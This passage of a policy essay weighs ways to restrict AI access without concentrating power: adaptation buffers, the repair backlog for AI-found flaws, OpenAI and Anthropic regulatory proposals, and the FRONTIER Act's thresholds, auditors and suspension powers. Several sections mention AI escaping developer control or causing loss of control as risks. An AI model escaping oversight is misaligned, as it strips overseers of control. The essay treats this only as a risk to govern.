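Unused powers, such as the challenge inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention, don't always come back. But a single use could be enough to centralize power if AI gave whoever controlled it a permanent advantage. AI Frontiers, which generally rejects the nuclear comparison, accepts that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting lead. In the past, broadcasters, software companies and foreign governments could keep resisting until a control weakened. Opponents of a government or company with such a lead might not get that chance.

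Repeated crises would add to this risk. If each crisis had a 20% chance of producing a control that nobody could remove, five crises would have a 67% chance of producing at least one such control. The 20% is a made-up figure for illustration, and nobody knows whether AI could make a control permanent. But a history of withdrawing controls is less reassuring if a single failure to withdraw one would be permanent.

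Bostrom makes the same kind of argument for strict controls, since society might not get a second try after a catastrophic leak either. The historical cases can't show whether leaks or controls are the greater danger, because society survived both in every case.

### Limits of the comparison

Six cases are too few to show how much each of the seven factors mattered on its own. Even if each factor were simply present or absent, there would be 128 possible combinations. The cases can still be evidence against a claim that one factor always decides the outcome.

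Most of the evidence is also American. Companies in the United States can sue the government, lobby Congress and publish their complaints, and a new president often reverses the last one's policies. A government with weaker courts and no competitive elections might find it much easier to keep a control in place. The cases from Britain and the international treaties add some variety, but not enough to test this.

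The six cases are also unusually contested. Scharre and Lamberth's history of arms control covers many others, from ancient bans on poison to modern ones on cluster munitions, and even it leaves out routine licences for things like explosives. The choice of cases can greatly change the result. Kaufman's sample gave an estimate that 6% of agencies had closed, while Lewis's gave 59%. Including uneventful restrictions might make drift look rarer than it does here, or it might add cases where restrictions slowly pushed small firms out without protest.

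## Ways to limit access without concentrating control

People who want safety without concentrated power have made two kinds of proposal. Some would restrict access less and use the time they gain to prepare for attacks. Others accept that governments will sometimes restrict AI models, and want laws that limit how officials do it. Either kind could remove a pressure that makes controls grow, or could leave that pressure in place and only turn informal licensing into legal licensing.

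### Adaptation buffers

Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, assumes that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread and asks what people can do before then. Her adaptation buffers work roughly like this:

1. Researchers test the newest models and forecast that one will soon have a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen.
2. A leading developer builds a model with that ability and keeps it private or adds safeguards.
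3. Governments, companies and hospitals prepare for the day when attackers have it too.
4. Training gets cheaper, other developers catch up, and eventually anyone can download a model that is good enough. The buffer is over.

Toner supports lengthening the buffer with earlier forecasts, which start it sooner, and limited restrictions, which delay its end. In 2025, she thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

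Her examples of preparation include teaching power companies about AI-driven attacks, building the best models into widely used security software, developing drugs that work against many viruses, and stockpiling protective equipment. Many of these don't involve AI.

Bernardi and colleagues made a more general case for adaptation in 2024. They divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes an attack harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these could mean better detection of intruders, warnings shared between companies, and spare equipment with a plan for quick repairs.

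One of their reasons was that access had already spread quickly. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

Adaptation buffers remove a cause of escalation. In the drift argument, officials treat each leak as a failure and widen the restriction to fix it. Toner expects leaks, so the restriction in her plan has to last only until the defences are ready. If the defences aren't ready in time, though, officials will have the same reason as before to extend the restriction.

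### The repair backlog

Project Glasswing was a real adaptation buffer, but so far its partners have found flaws much faster than anyone has fixed them. In November, Infosecurity Magazine reported on the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, a repair rate of about 4%.

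The low rate partly reflects how recent many of the reports are, and some of the flaws may not matter much. According to Clubic, attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded software flaws, a share that has barely changed. But the number of recorded flaws had more than doubled by mid-November, to over 100,000 for the year. If the share is steady, attackers are exploiting about 1,400, compared with about 700 in 2025.

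Large companies can repair software quickly. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October and credited language models for the volume, Krebs on Security reported. The volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have far less time. Even after they fix a flaw, a hospital running the old version remains exposed until somebody updates the software.

The US government has also proposed spending less on this work. In 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut almost $500 million and nearly a third of the jobs from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps companies and local governments defend their networks. Congress sets the budget, so the request did not itself cut anything. But a government that meant to rely on adaptation buffers would be asking for more money.

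In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. They also call for rewarding experts who find flaws in other systems as well as in technology companies' products. They admit that the federal government is bad at this kind of work because many agencies and legislators have to cooperate. Their approach also places no burden on AI companies, so somebody else has to pay for it.

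For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing. This is a good reason to expect defenders to use AI to find many flaws, but the ledger suggests that fixing them is harder.

### If the buffer is too short

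Whether Toner's plan works depends on how fast AI improves. She doubts society would cope if several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

Suppose a country needs three years to prepare, and the cost of a capability falls tenfold a year. By the delay formula used earlier, a restriction would have to make evasion 1,000 times as expensive to provide a buffer that long. The government would either accept a shorter buffer or look for much harsher controls, so fast progress could bring back the pressure for such controls that buffers were supposed to remove.

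Fast progress would undermine indefinite nonproliferation too, and Toner argues that preparing is still the better use of effort. That seems right for dangers that defences can reduce within a year or two, but it is less convincing for an engineered virus if a vaccine would take longer than the buffer.

Toner excludes loss of control over AI from her argument because, although societies have often adapted to criminals using dangerous tools, they have no experience with machines more capable than people. Bernardi and colleagues are more hopeful and include a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers among the risks society could adapt to. Someone who shares Toner's doubt could support both buffers against misuse and stricter rules for the most advanced systems. Those rules would be frontier targets, so they wouldn't have to spread to smaller developers every year.

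### Limits on officials

A buffer also requires somebody to decide who gets a head start. Anthropic made that decision in April 2026, and by late June the government did too. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of President Trump, accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to make that power temporary and subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps congressional override.

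In its example of what could go wrong in an election, an administration secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to the best models as a "trusted partner" and leaves out the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but no published rule forbids it.

The override would give Congress less power than it appears to. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision just by voting against it. Congress has to pass a law, which the president can veto, and overcoming a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress would have more power if each restriction expired unless lawmakers voted to extend it.

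Publishing the secret review framework, as policy advocates urged in September, would not require a new law. Several senators have also written to the administration asking for information about it. Publication would make it much harder for officials to widen the framework unnoticed, even if the test questions stayed secret, though it wouldn't stop them from wanting more control. The telephone equipment standard of the 1970s is an encouraging precedent, although its engineers had much simpler harms to measure.

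### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In early June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require government testing of frontier models before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines each provision. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would evaluate each model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

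The blueprint isn't a licensing regime, because a company doesn't need the government's approval. It also suits OpenAI, because the review couldn't stop its sales and a single federal law would replace differing state laws. However, the blueprint includes a "procurement gate" linked to government purchases, and FedRAMP shows how such conditions can become compulsory in practice.

Eight days after OpenAI, Anthropic published a plan that went further. As Khan summarizes it, the plan resembles the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, and the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. That same week, the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5. After the government lifted the order, Anthropic still asked for "strong regulation" that applied equally to all frontier developers.

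A power to block any model that fails a compulsory test is in effect a licensing power, even if the tests are fair. It could still be better than the June directive if the company knew the tests in advance and could challenge the result. After that directive, Anthropic has an obvious interest in predictable rules. Applying the same rules to every company would also stop competitors from gaining customers by testing less.

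Khan warns that neither testing nor measurement is ready for this. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. The OpenAI blueprint does not define "severe risk", and it leaves CAISI to work out the methods with the companies it would test. If Congress overrode state laws before those methods existed, there could be a period with no working rules at the state or federal level.

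### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose using a company's size, measured for example by annual spending on AI research, to decide whether to regulate it. Regulators already take this approach to insurance and finance, where products change too quickly for rules about each one. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems.

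Their main complaint about rules for individual models is that training compute, the usual trigger, is a poor and unstable guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that failed that month. Training compute is also awkward to measure, because companies would have to know whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

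A spending threshold removes one cause of drift, because a company that spends very little stays outside the rule however cheap a capability becomes. But a small developer could then legally copy a dangerous model a year or two later. Regulating companies works best alongside resilience because it isn't meant to stop this last stage of proliferation.

Dean Ball has also argued for independent audits. His 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed that government-authorized private bodies certify developers who volunteer. In return, developers would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse. This would give several bodies a say instead of one agency, but the legal protection would be valuable to developers. Ball wrote both papers before advising the White House or joining OpenAI.

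### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill on these questions is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which is before the U.S. House of Representatives. It combines a threshold for models with thresholds for companies, and gives bigger developers more duties:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
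| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending in three years | Publish a safety plan, register each year and hire an outside auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Hire a government-licensed auditor, which reports at least every six months |

Under the bill, officials would license auditors but not models. Registration comes close to a licence because a large developer may not operate a frontier model without it. But to register, the company only has to file information about itself and pay a fee, and the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting its model.

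Officials could raise the thresholds by regulation, but they would have to go back to Congress to lower them and cover smaller models as training became more efficient. Few proposals address drift so directly. The restriction also creates a gap. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer could soon match a model that took 10^26 operations while staying well below the threshold.

A company could also spend $20 billion building powerful AI, sell almost nothing, and escape the duties of a large developer, because the bill imposes them on a company only if it meets both the spending and revenue thresholds. This gap matters most to people who fear losing control of AI, since a model can be dangerous inside the company that built it.

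The licensed auditors would have a lot of discretion. They would judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough for the benefits of its models to outweigh the risk of catastrophe, and experts disagree enormously about this. They couldn't ban a model, but they would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Developers would choose and hire their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The bill counters this with rules on independence and requires the government to revoke an auditor's licence for serious failures.

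#### The power to stop a model

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model giving weapons help that isn't publicly available or escaping its developer's control.

The secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The company would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making new written findings. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to four congressional committees within three days. Congress would have no special power to override an order.

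Courts could review final orders but not provisional ones, except for claims that the law itself was unconstitutional. The June directive lasted 18 days, so under this bill a similar order could have ended before a judge considered whether the evidence supported it. But the bill would have helped Anthropic in other ways, by requiring the government to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and, at a hearing, show the company the information it relied on.

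The bill would also make this procedure the only way for anyone in the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction made for that reason. But a president could still restrict a model by citing a different reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. The June directive, for example, was an export control.

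#### Where the bill stands

Six House members, three from each party, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which lists no action after the bill's referral to two committees that day. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add language on containing models after the Hugging Face hack. Saxena (2026) notes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

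The bill will expire when a new Congress begins in January unless it passes in the next few weeks. Democrats are set to control both chambers then (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). That may improve the chances of limits on the president's power, though the president could veto them.

### Incumbents and the alternative to law

Critics worry that the biggest AI companies will shape these laws for their own benefit. Khan describes mandatory audits and evaluations as a "tollbooth" that a start-up meets just as it becomes able to compete at the frontier. The companies being regulated will also usually know the most about the technology, so they can influence an agency that keeps updating its standards.

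Compliance is a bigger barrier to new companies under some proposals than others. A $5 million audit would equal only half a percent of the $1 billion in spending that makes a company "large" under the FRONTIER Act. Waiting months for test results could cost a start-up much more. Incumbents' influence over the rules is harder to limit, although public comment periods and published reasons for decisions at least let outsiders object.

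Defenders of legislation reply that officials already have the power and use it without rules. The Center for American Progress points out that the government pulled two models from the market and delayed a third without explicit authority from Congress to control releases. If Congress does nothing, whoever is president will make the next such decision in secret too. This is a strong argument for limiting executive power, but a weaker one for the new powers in the same bill. Congress could require disclosure and court review without giving the commerce secretary a permanent right to stop models.

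The FRONTIER Act would also restrict what states can do about transparency, audits and incident reporting. Fewer governments would then make the rules, although state attorneys general could sue developers who broke the federal ones. The limits on new state obligations would take effect immediately, while large developers would have up to a year to publish safety plans. Khan warned about this kind of gap in OpenAI's blueprint.

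### Access for researchers

Another way to spread power is to give more independent researchers access to advanced models. In 2024 the National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which offers scientists computing power, data and access to some companies' models. That year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their models in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan note that people on both sides of the argument about AI's dangers support safe harbours, but say they have seen no concrete federal action.

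Researchers can do some of their work without a model's weights. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager suggested that companies could offer research interfaces that let outsiders study or modify a model without being able to copy it. Outsiders could then check a company's safety claims or a government's reasons for restricting a model. In June 2026 Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with other models because it had access to all of them, but independent researchers lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

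Research access can become another form of gatekeeping if companies admit only friendly scientists. A public body could instead choose applicants by published criteria, as science agencies do with grants, and let rejected applicants appeal. It would still have to turn some people away, since a model that is too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to give to everyone who claims to be a researcher.
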